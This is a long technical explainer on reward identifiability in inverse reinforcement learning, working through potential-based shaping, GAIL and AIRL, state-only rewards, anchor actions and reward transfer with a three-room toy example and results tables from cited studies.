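Ng, Harada and Russell explained in 1999 how rewards as different as these can produce the same behaviour. They took any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and added a term to the reward:

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added term gives the agent γΦ(s′) when it moves into state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it acts there one step later. Discounting multiplies the later amount by γ, so the two cancel. Over any route, only −Φ(s₀) from the starting state remains. The agent can't influence that amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other added term preserves the best policy under all possible dynamics.

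The log-policy reward is the true reward shaped by the agent's own value function. The soft values of the three rooms are 9.8157 for S, 10.5273 for G and 9.5273 for W. For the left door, shaping with Φ = V gives 0 + 0.9 × 10.5273 − 9.8157 = −0.341, as in the table. The value function accounts for everything that follows from being in a room, so shaping with it moves the benefit of reaching G earlier, to the moment when the agent picks the door.

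Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given soft-optimal policy under given dynamics. With σ = 1, they are

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v then turns out to be the agent's soft value function under that reward. Setting v to 0 gives the log-policy reward, and setting it to the agent's real values gives the real reward. The observer has no way to choose between them from the policy, because behaviour reveals the sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future without showing how the sum divides.

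Cao and colleagues also compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent probabilities in the policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In the three rooms, there are six unknown rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers are free, one for each room. The reward is even less determined for a strictly optimal agent, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

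The count assumes that the observer knows the discount factor. An observer who restricts the reward to rooms and wrongly believes the agent discounts at 0.5 will again get a perfect fit, but will conclude that G beats W by 1.8, because 0.5 × 1.8 gives the same 0.9 at the door.

### What GAIL and AIRL end up with

Suppose GAIL's copy still picks doors at random, and both it and the agent start in S. The best discriminator then gives a D of 0.59 for the left door and 0.37 for the right one. It gives the same 0.59 for everything in G and 0.37 for everything in W, only because the agent is in G more often than the copy and in W less often. Rawat and Rust point out that occupancy depends on the dynamics, so a reward taken from D depends on the dynamics of the training environment.

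Even this information disappears once the copy matches the agent and D is 1/2 everywhere. An agent trained from scratch on that constant reward would be indifferent between G and W and go left half the time.

AIRL retains more, since its f becomes the agent's advantage, log π. But the observer wants only the reward term g, without the shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). If g may depend on the action, it can absorb any change in h. In the three rooms, g equals the true reward when h = V and the log policy when h = 0, and the discriminator is equally accurate in both cases. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also concludes that the extra term does not reduce the shaping ambiguity of an action-dependent AIRL reward.

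Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. With an action-dependent reward, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function. When the reward term g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant.

The difference matters when someone swaps the doors in S, so that left leads to W and right leads to G. An agent with the true reward would now go right with probability 0.711. The log-policy reward, in effect, captures the original agent's habit of going left rather than its preference for G. Under that reward, the left door still earns −0.341 and the two rooms beyond are still equally good, so the agent goes left, into W, with probability 0.711.

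The prediction is wrong because the observer attached the shaping to the door. If the observer had instead recorded −0.341 for moving from S to G and −1.241 for moving from S to W, regardless of the door used, the right door would earn −0.341 after the swap and the prediction would be correct. The data from before the swap don't distinguish a reward for the door from a reward for the destination.

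### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in some range. They prove two theorems about rewards that are disentangled under all dynamics, both assuming that the true reward depends only on the state.

According to the first theorem, a reward learned by IRL is disentangled under all dynamics if it too depends only on the state, it leads to the right policy in the training environment, and that environment meets a "decomposability condition". The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

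The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If neither reward depends on the action, this term must be the same whichever action the agent takes in s, so all the states the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential Φ. When links join all the states, Φ is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

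The second theorem is the converse: a reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The proof uses a three-state world in which the action-dependent reward fails after the doors swap, much as above. As printed, the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it does not hold for all of them. Ng and his co-authors had already shown that shaping based on the state actually reached leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, so a reward with such shaping can be disentangled without depending only on the current state. The theorem is still a valid warning about rewards that depend on actions.

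In the three rooms, a state-only reward recovers part of the true reward. The agent's odds at the doors show that γ times the difference between G and W is 0.9, so the reward for G is 1 higher than the reward for W. This stays correct when the doors swap. But S leads to G and W, while G and W lead only to S, so S isn't linked to G or W. The decomposability condition therefore fails, and the potential of S can differ from theirs.

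If S has a potential of 0 and the other two rooms have a potential of 1, the shaped reward is 0.9 in S, 0 in G and −1 in W. This reward produces the same behaviour as the true reward while the agent moves between these rooms. But someone reading the numbers would get the strange idea that the agent likes S best, leaves only because it must, and chooses G as the less unpleasant of two exits.

If the agent becomes able to stay in S, the two rewards lead to different optimal behaviour. Under the shaped reward, an agent that starts in S gets a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 by staying forever and 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74 by going back and forth between S and G. Under the true reward, it gets 0 by staying and the same 4.74 by going back and forth. A strictly optimal agent would therefore never leave S under the shaped reward, but would keep visiting G under the true reward.

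An observer can rule out the shaped reward by watching the agent when it is able to stay in a room. The agent can then reach S, G and W from S in one step, so all three rooms are linked. A soft-optimal agent would stay on 31 per cent of its turns in S under the true reward, and on 58 per cent under the shaped reward.

### How much the premises carry

The first premise is that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose instead that the agent cares nothing for G but likes the left door, with a reward of 0.9 for using it. It will go left with probability 0.711, as before. A state-only model will fit this behaviour perfectly but wrongly assign G a reward 1 higher than W's. The restriction to states therefore misleads the observer here, although it helped in the first case and the data are the same in both. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy the restriction, because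 people's actions usually have a cost or a pleasure of their own.

The observer can sometimes detect a violation of the state-only assumption. The two doors in G lead to the same place, so no state-only reward can explain a preference for one of them. If the observer sees such a preference, actions must matter to the agent in at least that room. But if the agent chooses the two doors equally often, that doesn't prove that actions don't matter to it in S.

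Decomposability is easier to check when the observer knows the dynamics. Fu and colleagues say that all their experimental environments satisfy it, and that any world where the agent can reach every state from every other will satisfy it if the agent can also stay put in each state. Worlds with strictly alternating phases tend not to satisfy it. In a game where players take turns, for instance, no position leads in one step both to a position where White moves and to one where Black moves.

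The theorem about AIRL itself also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning each action in each state has one certain outcome. Fu and colleagues prove that if this assumption and the decomposability condition hold, and AIRL reaches its optimum with a state-only g, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant. They don't state the determinism assumption in their first theorem, but its proof seems to need it too. When outcomes are uncertain, only the expected potential of the next state has to be the same for every action, so the potentials of individual states can still be quite different.

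Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. From the middle state, the agent stays or moves to one of the other two, each with probability one third, and it can never leave those two. All the states are linked, yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward remains undetermined. They are right if every action in the middle state has the same random outcome, because the agent's choices then have no effect and can't reveal its reward. But they specify only the transition probabilities averaged over the agent's policy. If three actions each led reliably to a different state and the agent chose evenly among them, the averages would be the same, and the observer could identify a state-only reward up to a constant.

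Zhang and colleagues propose replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of these averaged probabilities and I is the identity matrix. The three rooms meet this condition, since P − I has rank 2, but the observer still can't tell a reward of 0.9 in S from a reward of 0. The rank condition is therefore not sufficient. Averaging over the policy discards the comparison between actions, which contains the information about rewards.

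The reward can sometimes be identified even when the dynamics are random. In Fu and colleagues' 16-state worlds, comparing the four actions in each state gives three equations, so there are 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials. With randomly drawn transition probabilities, only a constant potential will normally satisfy them all. This explains why their experiment recovered the state-only reward correctly, although the theorem covers only deterministic dynamics.

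### Which ambiguities matter

In the thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Skalse argues that the standard for an IRL method depends on its purpose. An inferred reward that doesn't match the demonstrator's true intentions can still be good enough for an engineer who only wants to imitate the demonstrator, as long as it helps the imitation, but not for someone who wants to understand an agent's motives. Skalse focuses on understanding motives and works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under the most common behavioural models, drawing in part on the earlier joint paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

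The three rooms show that an ambiguity that is harmless for one purpose can be serious for another. The table gives the soft-optimal agent's choices in S under three rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well.

| Reward | Original rooms | Doors swapped | Staying in S allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1 in G, 0 elsewhere | G 71%, W 29% | G 71%, W 29% | G 49%, W 20%, stay 31% |
| Shaped, by room: 0.9 in S, 0 in G, −1 in W | G 71%, W 29% | G 71%, W 29% | G 30%, W 12%, stay 58% |
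| Log policy, by door | G 71%, W 29% | G 29%, W 71% | No prediction |

The true reward, the shaped state-only reward and the log policy all predict the agent's behaviour in the original rooms. If the doors may swap, an observer has to exclude the log policy, but either reward still works. If the agent is allowed to stay in S, only the true reward gives the right prediction. The log policy gives none, because it has no entry for an action the agent never had. Finding out which room the agent likes best requires the true reward even if nothing changes.

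### Deadlines, second environments and patience

The agent in the three rooms acts forever, so future rewards always affect its choices in the same way. With a deadline, an agent that expects no final payoff chooses its last move based on immediate rewards alone. If it is in S with one move left and wants only to act in G, it will pick a door at random, because it will never get to act in G. An agent that prefers the left door itself will go left with probability 0.711 even on its last move.

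Kim and colleagues studied this kind of problem in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for soft-optimal agents with deterministic dynamics, a fixed horizon and a reward that doesn't change over time. Their result, as Rawat and Rust summarise it, requires the graph of possible moves to be coverable and aperiodic. Coverable means roughly that the agent can reach all of the graph in the time available. Aperiodic means that the numbers of steps in which the agent can return to a state aren't all multiples of the same number greater than one. The three rooms aren't aperiodic, because the agent can return to S only after an even number of steps.

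Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random dynamics and to any known final reward. They show that in a periodic world, adding a constant c to the reward in one phase of the cycle and subtracting c/γ in the next doesn't affect behaviour, so an observer can't tell the two rewards apart. With c = 0.9, this turns the true reward of the three rooms into 0.9, 0 and −1. Letting the agent stay in S breaks the cycle. Their theorem then guarantees that two-move episodes starting from S identify every reward up to a constant, including rewards for using particular doors. The observer still has to see enough episodes to estimate how the policy depends on the time left.

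The best-known result of Cao and colleagues is that, for agents without a deadline, an observer can identify the reward up to a constant by watching two agents that share it but act under sufficiently different dynamics or with different discount factors. This holds even when the reward depends on actions. Many rewards fit the behaviour in each environment, but the true reward must fit both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. The method fails if there are nontrivial potentials, one for each environment, that turn the true reward into the same shaped reward.

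Swapping the doors gives a second environment, in which an agent that wants G goes right and one that likes the left door still goes left. The observer can then tell whether the reward depends on the room or the door. But a potential of 0 in S and 1 in the other two rooms has the same effect in both environments, so the observer still can't tell whether S is worth 0 or 0.9.

Observing a less patient agent does not help on this point either. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that wants G goes left with probability 0.62, while one that prefers the left door still goes left with probability 0.711, so the observer can distinguish a preference for the door from a preference for G. But every choice the agent makes in S leads out of S, so the observer never sees it choose between S and another room. The number of environments can therefore be misleading, because an added environment helps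 here only if it forces the agent to make this missing comparison.

In practice, the two environments must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues note that if they are nearly alike, the equations become poorly conditioned, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

Observing two agents can even create false certainty about their reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but discount the future differently, by amounts that the observer doesn't know. In the paper's toy problem with two experts, exactly one reward, up to a constant, fitted the experts' behaviour for each pair of discount factors that the researchers tried. That reward could still be wrong, and about 40 per cent of the rewards found this way did badly on new tasks. In the full versions of the problems the researchers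 designed, a reward could fit only if the discount factors were the true ones, which suggests that more varied evidence can rule out wrong discount factors.

### A known payoff

Often an observer can't change the environment or wait for a deadline, and the agent clearly cares about actions as well as states. Economists then usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. They call it a normalising action or an anchor action, and an option to do nothing is a natural candidate. Writing a₀ for the anchor, the choice formula gives

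V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

Everything on the right except V is known or observable, so this is a system of linear equations with one equation and one unknown per state. It has a single solution when γ is below 1. Once the observer has solved for V, they can work out the reward for every other action from its probability. The anchors supply exactly as many numbers as the observations leave undetermined.

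*Deep PQR* (2020) combines this idea with adversarial training. It first estimates the agent's policy with a method such as GAIL or AIRL, then uses the anchor to obtain Q, and then computes the reward. This procedure provably recovers the true reward uniquely if the anchor's reward is correct and the dynamics are known. Adversarial training supplies only the policy, while the anchor separates present reward from future reward. Rawat and Rust mention a result by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that replaces the anchor with a weaker assumption, requiring only some known policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

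Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) build the anchor into AIRL itself. Before each chapter, a reader decides whether to continue, and continuing may cost money. Her decision depends on how much she expects to enjoy the chapter and how much she looks forward to the rest of the story. A reward that depended only on the state couldn't properly represent the cost of access, and an unrestricted reward would mix enjoyment with anticipation.

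The reader can always quit. Lee and colleagues set the payoff for quitting to 0, and also set h to 0 for the state of having quit, from which nobody returns. At the end of training f equals log π, so for the act of quitting it reduces to

−h(s) = log π(quit|s)

The value of being at a given point in the story is minus the logarithm of the probability of quitting there. If 10 per cent of readers quit when chapter 5 is next and 20 per cent quit when chapter 6 is next, the values at those points are 2.30 and 1.61. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading chapter 5 is log 0.9 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 1.61, or about 0.75.

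Lee and colleagues used neural networks to process the chapters' text and allowed for unobserved differences between readers. They then simulated other ways of charging. Free access helped readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes and could lead them to buy more later. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free kept readers going and raised revenue. Rawat and Rust also cite the study as one of two in which a model estimated on a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behaviour in a field experiment. This supports the anchor better than a good fit could.

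Fit alone can't test the anchor, because the model reproduces the observed policy whatever payoff the researcher assigns to the anchor. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes in passing that the optimal policy is the same for every choice of anchor and every value of its reward. Suppose that chapter 4 ends on a cliffhanger, and that quitting just before chapter 5 has a true payoff of −1. The value at that point is then 1.30, and the true reward for reading chapter 5 is −0.25. Readers dislike the chapter but get through it because stopping there would be worse. The model with a payoff of 0 instead assigns chapter 5 a positive reward, which would mean that readers enjoy it. It also underrates chapter 4 by 0.9, because it attributes some of that chapter's reward to looking forward to chapter 5.

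The same thing happens in the three rooms. If the observer assumes a reward of 0 for the right door in S and for one door in each of the other rooms, the equations give G and W the same value and the left door a reward of 0.9. The reward assumed in G removes the agent's actual goal from the inferred rewards, and the goal's effect appears instead as a preference for the left door.

Some forecasts are still correct when the anchor is wrong. If a publisher raises the price of a chapter, and the researcher knows how much this lowers the reward for reading it, the true and mistaken rewards both fall by the same amount. They still differ only by shaping, so they predict the same response as long as the dynamics are unchanged. Cutting chapter 5, so that chapter 4 leads straight to chapter 6, changes the dynamics. The mistaken model's reward for chapter 4 is too low, so it will then overestimate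 how many readers quit before chapter 4.

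## Whether learned rewards hold in changed environments

Observers infer rewards largely to predict what an agent will do after something changes. But most of the evidence that a learned reward is good comes from the environment where the observer learned it. A reward can perform well there and still misrepresent the agent's preferences.

### Three ways to test a learned reward

In a held-out test, the researcher sets aside part of the recorded behaviour and checks whether the model predicts it, as Ziebart's team did with taxi trips. A policy that imitates the behaviour without learning a reward can also pass this test, so passing shows only that the model captures the agent's tendencies in familiar conditions.

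In a retraining test, the researcher keeps the learned reward, discards the copying policy and trains a new policy from scratch in the same environment. A pass shows that the reward is enough by itself to reproduce the behaviour. In a transfer test, the researcher trains the new policy in an environment with different dynamics, where the agent's actions no longer have the same effects.

The three-room example, in which the agent prefers to be in G, shows how the results can differ. The agent enters G on 71 per cent of its moves from S, whether or not the doors are swapped. The table gives the corresponding percentage for policies based on three learned rewards.

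| Learned reward | Held-out test: the copy | Retraining test | Transfer test: doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's final discriminator | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| AIRL, reward attached to doors | 71% | 71% | 29% |
| AIRL, reward attached to rooms | 71% | 71% | 71% |

A transfer test shows only whether a learned reward holds under the kind of change the researcher makes. The shaped reward of 0.9 in S, 0 in G and −1 in W passes when the doors swap, but fails when the agent becomes able to stay in S. The researcher also needs something to compare the new policy with, which in a simulation can be the true reward. The commuter's neighbour has no true reward to consult, and has to wait until the council closes a road to see what the commuter does.

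Chen and colleagues tested their loop-free method and eight others, including AIRL, by training new policies on the learned rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. They measured how often the policies reached the goal in the mazes and how many tasks they finished in the kitchen. The loop-free method came first or close to first in most settings. Chen and colleagues describe its rewards as transferable, but the new policies ran in the original environments, so these results don't show how the rewards would perform if the dynamics changed.

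Another of their experiments suggests that a retraining test may also measure how easy a reward is to learn from. The second stage of their method sets the level of the long-run values in each state. Changing these levels changes the reward only by a shaping term, which in theory does not change the best policy, although the terms may not cancel where an episode ends. Yet results were worse on every task without the second stage. This could be because of how episodes end, or because the differently shaped reward was harder for the new policies to learn from.

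Chen and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one. For AIRL, the correlation ranged from 0.44 in the kitchen to 0.77 in the largest maze. A reward that correlates poorly with the true one can still predict behaviour well. In the three rooms, when each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it, the reward attached to doors has a correlation of −0.12 with the true reward. The shaped reward attached to rooms predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly after the doors swap, although its correlation is even lower, at −0.34.

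### AIRL's transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned by AIRL transfer in three settings, starting with their random 16-state worlds. They learned rewards in one world, drew new transition probabilities, and computed the best policy for each reward in the new world. The policy for the state-only reward performed as well as the policy for the true reward. The policy for the reward that could depend on actions did only slightly better than choosing actions at random, because each action now led somewhere else and a bonus for taking it no longer made sense.

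In the second setting, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze towards a goal. The way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the new policy to take the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third setting changes the agent's body instead of its surroundings. Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged walker, the "ant", to run forwards, and AIRL learned a state-only reward from recordings of it. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The original ant ran with its body turned sideways, a gait that the damaged one couldn't use. A new policy trained on the learned reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled with the two hind legs.

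| Method | Disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, state-only reward, new policy | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, unrestricted reward, new policy | −44.8 |
| GAIL, copied policy without retraining | −58.8 |

The new gait is good evidence that the learned reward represents moving forwards, since no demonstration showed a crawling ant. But the ant scores only about halfway between the GAIL copy and an ant trained on the true reward, so Fu and colleagues' claim that such rewards produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior" is too generous here.

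The comparison with GAIL is also somewhat unfair to GAIL, because AIRL's new policy could train with the damaged body, while the GAIL policy had to use the old gait unchanged. AIRL with an unrestricted reward is a fairer comparison, because it also trains a new policy. Fu and colleagues report that all the alternatives to state-only AIRL failed to move the ant forwards. The trajectory-level method failed even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states isn't sufficient when the method learns the original task badly.

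Restricting the reward to states also halved AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah, where nothing changed between training and testing. Fu and colleagues don't explain the drop. The demonstrator's reward may have depended partly on its actions, for example through a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot express. Or training may simply have gone less well. An observer who sees such a drop should at least doubt that the agent cares only about states, and the argument for transfer depends on that assumption.

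### The optimiser can change the reward

Some later studies found that AIRL imitated poorly, including, according to Zhang and colleagues, Tucker, Gleave and Russell's 2018 work on video games. Others found that its rewards transferred poorly, even after researchers replaced the original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC). Zhang and colleagues argue that SAC contributed to the poor transfer.

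SAC adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward that it maximises. Zhang and colleagues compare it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they treat as maximising the reward alone. They suppose that the agent maximises a state-only reward r without any entropy bonus, and that AIRL with SAC learns a reward r′ under which the copy behaves like the agent. Subtracting one set of value equations from the other gives

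r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)]

Here f can be any function of the state, so the two middle terms are ordinary shaping. The last term is a penalty for moving to states where the agent spreads its choices widely, and it offsets the bonus that SAC gives the copy there. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the penalty would be 0.62 for moving to a room where the agent uses two doors equally often, and zero for moving to a room that it always leaves by the same door. The penalty depends on how the agent behaved under the old dynamics, so it can be wrong under new ones.

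This argument does not apply to two kinds of agent. If the agent is soft-optimal at the same temperature, as the derivation of AIRL assumes, its value equations include the entropy bonus and the extra term cancels. If the agent always takes a single best action, log π is log 1, so the term is zero.

A simpler reason to avoid SAC may be that AIRL's training reward, r̂ = f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds another. When the copy matches the agent, r̂ is zero for every action, which gives PPO no signal to change the policy. SAC's extra bonus still rewards randomness, which moves the copy away from the agent until the discriminator penalises the difference.

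PPO clearly worked better than SAC for learning the reward in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They ran five transfer tests, each with five random seeds. Three tests moved rewards between mazes with different walls, one repeated the disabled-ant test, and one doubled the length of the ant's legs. The best method learned the reward using PPO and then trained the new policy using SAC. In all five tests, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Rewards learned using SAC did badly whichever optimiser trained the new policy.

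Zhang and colleagues also tested the rewards from five random points late in training, to check that they hadn't just stopped training at a lucky moment, and found similar results. Their transfer results are stronger than Fu and colleagues', though the environments are from the same two families.

AIRL imitated the agent better with SAC than with the other optimiser, but the reward it learned with SAC transferred less well. Anyone who chose between the two rewards by comparing imitation quality would have picked the one that transferred worse.

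### States the agent never visited

Changing the environment often takes the agent to states that the demonstrations don't include. An adversarial reward model has very little information about such states. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s with frequency ρ_E(s,a), and the copy does so with frequency ρ_π(s,a). Discriminator training then pushes f(s,a) up or down in proportion to

ρ_E(s,a)(1 − D) − ρ_π(s,a)D

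If neither the agent nor the copy ever visits a state, both terms are zero, and the value of f there depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalises from other states. If only the copy visits the state, as often happens early in training, training always pushes f down until the copy has learned to stay away. How low f ends up depends partly on how long the copy took to learn this, which is not evidence about the agent.

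An observer can learn about the reward of a state that the agent could have entered but never did. Suppose S has a third door to a cellar, from which both exits lead back to S, and the agent never uses that door in 1,000 visits to S. The observer can be about 95 per cent confident that the probability of using it is below 0.3 per cent. For a soft-optimal agent, this implies a cellar reward of about −5 or less. But rewards of −10 and −50 fit the record almost equally well. If the agent later has to choose between the cellar and an attic that it avoided just as completely, the observer can't predict which it will pick.

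A milder version of the problem occurs when the data contain few visits to S. The reward attached to rooms depends on the log-odds of the two doors in S, which are 0.9. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.07 after 1,000 visits, but 0.7 after ten, which is almost as large as the log-odds themselves.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this weakness for IRL in general by asking how much the agent's policy would change if its reward changed slightly in a given direction, such as a little more for the cellar. The more the policy would change, the fewer demonstrations the observer needs to estimate the reward in that direction. Shaping and changes to rewards in states the agent can't reach wouldn't change the policy at all, so the observer can't learn about them even from unlimited demonstrations.

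This could account for part of the disabled ant's shortfall. The demonstrations came from an ant with four working legs, so they presumably included few states like those of an ant crawling on two. In those states, the new policy depended on how a neural network happened to generalise.

### How different the observed environments must be

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who knows an agent's exact policy in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues credit Rolland and colleagues (2022) with a similar result under the same assumption, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) with conditions under which a reward learned from demonstrations transfers. All these results concern soft-optimal agents and IRL in general, so they don't guarantee that adversarial training will find the right reward.

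According to Villin and colleagues, a reward learned in one environment transfers only to environments where behaviour depends on largely the same features of the reward. Researchers measure this overlap with principal angles. They treat a reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for each action in each state, and compare the directions in which shaping can move the point in each environment. An angle of zero means that the same ambiguity about the reward remains in both environments.

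The three rooms have six coordinates, one for each door. Raising the potential of G by 1 and lowering that of W by 1 changes the rewards as follows:

| Environment | S, left | S, right | G, either door | W, either door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rooms | +0.9 | −0.9 | −1 | +1 |
| Doors swapped | −0.9 | +0.9 | −1 | +1 |

The angle between these two directions is 65 degrees, so the second environment removes much of the ambiguity between liking a door and liking a room. The other two principal angles are zero. One corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. The other corresponds to changing the potential of S relative to G and W, so watching the agent in both environments still doesn't reveal how much it likes S.

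If the doors in S are only partly swapped, so that each leads to the wrong room one time in ten, the angle falls to about 5.5 degrees. An agent that wants G then goes left 67 per cent of the time, and one that likes the left door does so 71 per cent of the time. The observer can still tell them apart in principle, but needs nearly 600 visits to S for the gap to reach two standard errors. With the doors fully swapped, the agents go left 29 and 71 per cent of the time, and about five visits are enough.

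### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Even an identifiable reward has to be estimated from limited data, and errors in the estimate affect predictions about the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of handling these errors. The observer has an expert's recorded choices from a source environment and some transitions from a target environment, which need not come from an expert. In the usual two-stage method, the observer estimates the reward from the source, then treats it as exact when computing the best policy for the target. In the coupled method, the observer solves the equations for both environments at once.

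Coupling helps when the estimated source values don't quite satisfy the source equations. The two-stage method passes the resulting reward error uncorrected into the target's value equations. The coupled method calculates that error from the remaining mismatch in the source equations and subtracts it, so small misfits cancel to a first approximation. Neither method removes errors in the estimated source dynamics.

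Hao and colleagues call their method minimax because one set of functions represents values and another penalises violations of the value equations. It has no discriminator comparing an agent with a copy, so it isn't a form of adversarial imitation. It also relies on an anchor. In their experiment, this was the reward for giving no treatment, which they assumed they knew.

The experiment used a simulator of sepsis patients with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. Hao and colleagues made a target environment by altering how patients respond, and also changed the discount factor and the temperature. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, they obtained these results at the lowest target temperature:

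| Method | Squared error in target state values | Squared error in reward | Regret of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 83.38 | 5.632 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 6.739 | 4.756 | 0.168 |
| Two-stage with a jointly learned correction | 6.415 | 18.62 | 0.168 |

Regret is how much worse the new policy does than the best one. Coupling reduced the error in the values by 92 per cent but regret by less than 2 per cent. The more accurate values would greatly help a researcher predict how well patients will fare, but would do little to improve a treatment policy.

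A reward that transfers well may still be an inaccurate guide to preferences. The policy in the last row was as good as the coupled method's, although the squared error in its reward was almost four times as large. Hao and colleagues trace the difference to errors in the values for giving no treatment, which affect every reward recovered by comparison with that action.

The method also needs source data that covers the situations that matter in the target. In the theoretical bound, the error grows with the ratio between how often the best target policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the source data. The error shrinks with the square root of the amount of source data, so if the largest ratio doubles, keeping the same bound can require four times as much data. If the expert never encountered a situation that the best target policy visits, the ratio is infinite and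 the bound provides no guarantee.

### Letting the observer choose the environment

If some environments reveal much more than others, an observer who can choose between them should need fewer demonstrations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studied an early form of this idea, also for IRL in general. In its setting, a person's reward in each task is the sum of a private reward, which is the same in every task, and a known reward for that task. For example, a driver may care about courtesy to other road users whether she is parking or commuting.

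Amin and colleagues assume that the person always acts optimally and has a private reward that depends only on the state. An observer who can design the tasks can then find this reward. In every state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state where the reward is 0. The observer adds a known positive or negative amount to the reward for staying and sees whether she stays. If she stays when the observer adds −0.5, her private reward for that state is at least 0.5. Each round halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. If all private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to find each of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

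Usually the observer can't design the tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore consider a machine that acts for the person in tasks that may arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The person corrects it only when its policy is worse than hers by more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out the half of the ellipsoid in which the machine's policy would have been at least as good as hers, and the machine then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid. With d unknown reward parameters, the machine makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes.

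The machine can satisfy this bound without learning the person's reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the machine can do it well every time after one demonstration, and it learns nothing more about what she wants. A long run without mistakes may therefore mean only that the tasks have been similar.

Villin and colleagues study an observer who can choose from a fixed list of environments but can't design new ones. A robotics laboratory, for example, may be able to change an object's friction easily, while every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. The observer first collects demonstrations from each environment in turn, until the estimated reward is accurate enough to guide the choice. After that, the observer always picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still poorly estimated. In the three rooms, an observer who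 has watched the agent for a long time in the original layout would learn little by watching it there again. Swapping the doors would help the observer distinguish a preference for a room from a preference for its door, and letting the agent stay in S would show how much it likes S.

Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough initial demonstrations, the worst loss across the listed environments is at most of the order of

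d_⋆ d_U / N

where N is the number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d_⋆ is a related number that allows for random outcomes. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and requires that the observer doesn't collect too many demonstrations between choices. The loss is how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward does than the agent's own, under the agent's true reward. The length of the list affects only the initial phase. For an observer who simply keeps cycling through the list, the corresponding bound grows with the number of environments, even if most of them are redundant.

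For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term that depends on how strongly behaviour there responds to parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations from the listed environments can't reduce this term.

To test the method, Villin and colleagues generated random problems with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, or from one of them, and measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The environments differed from each other about equally in some lists and unevenly in others. The table shows average losses over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

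| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
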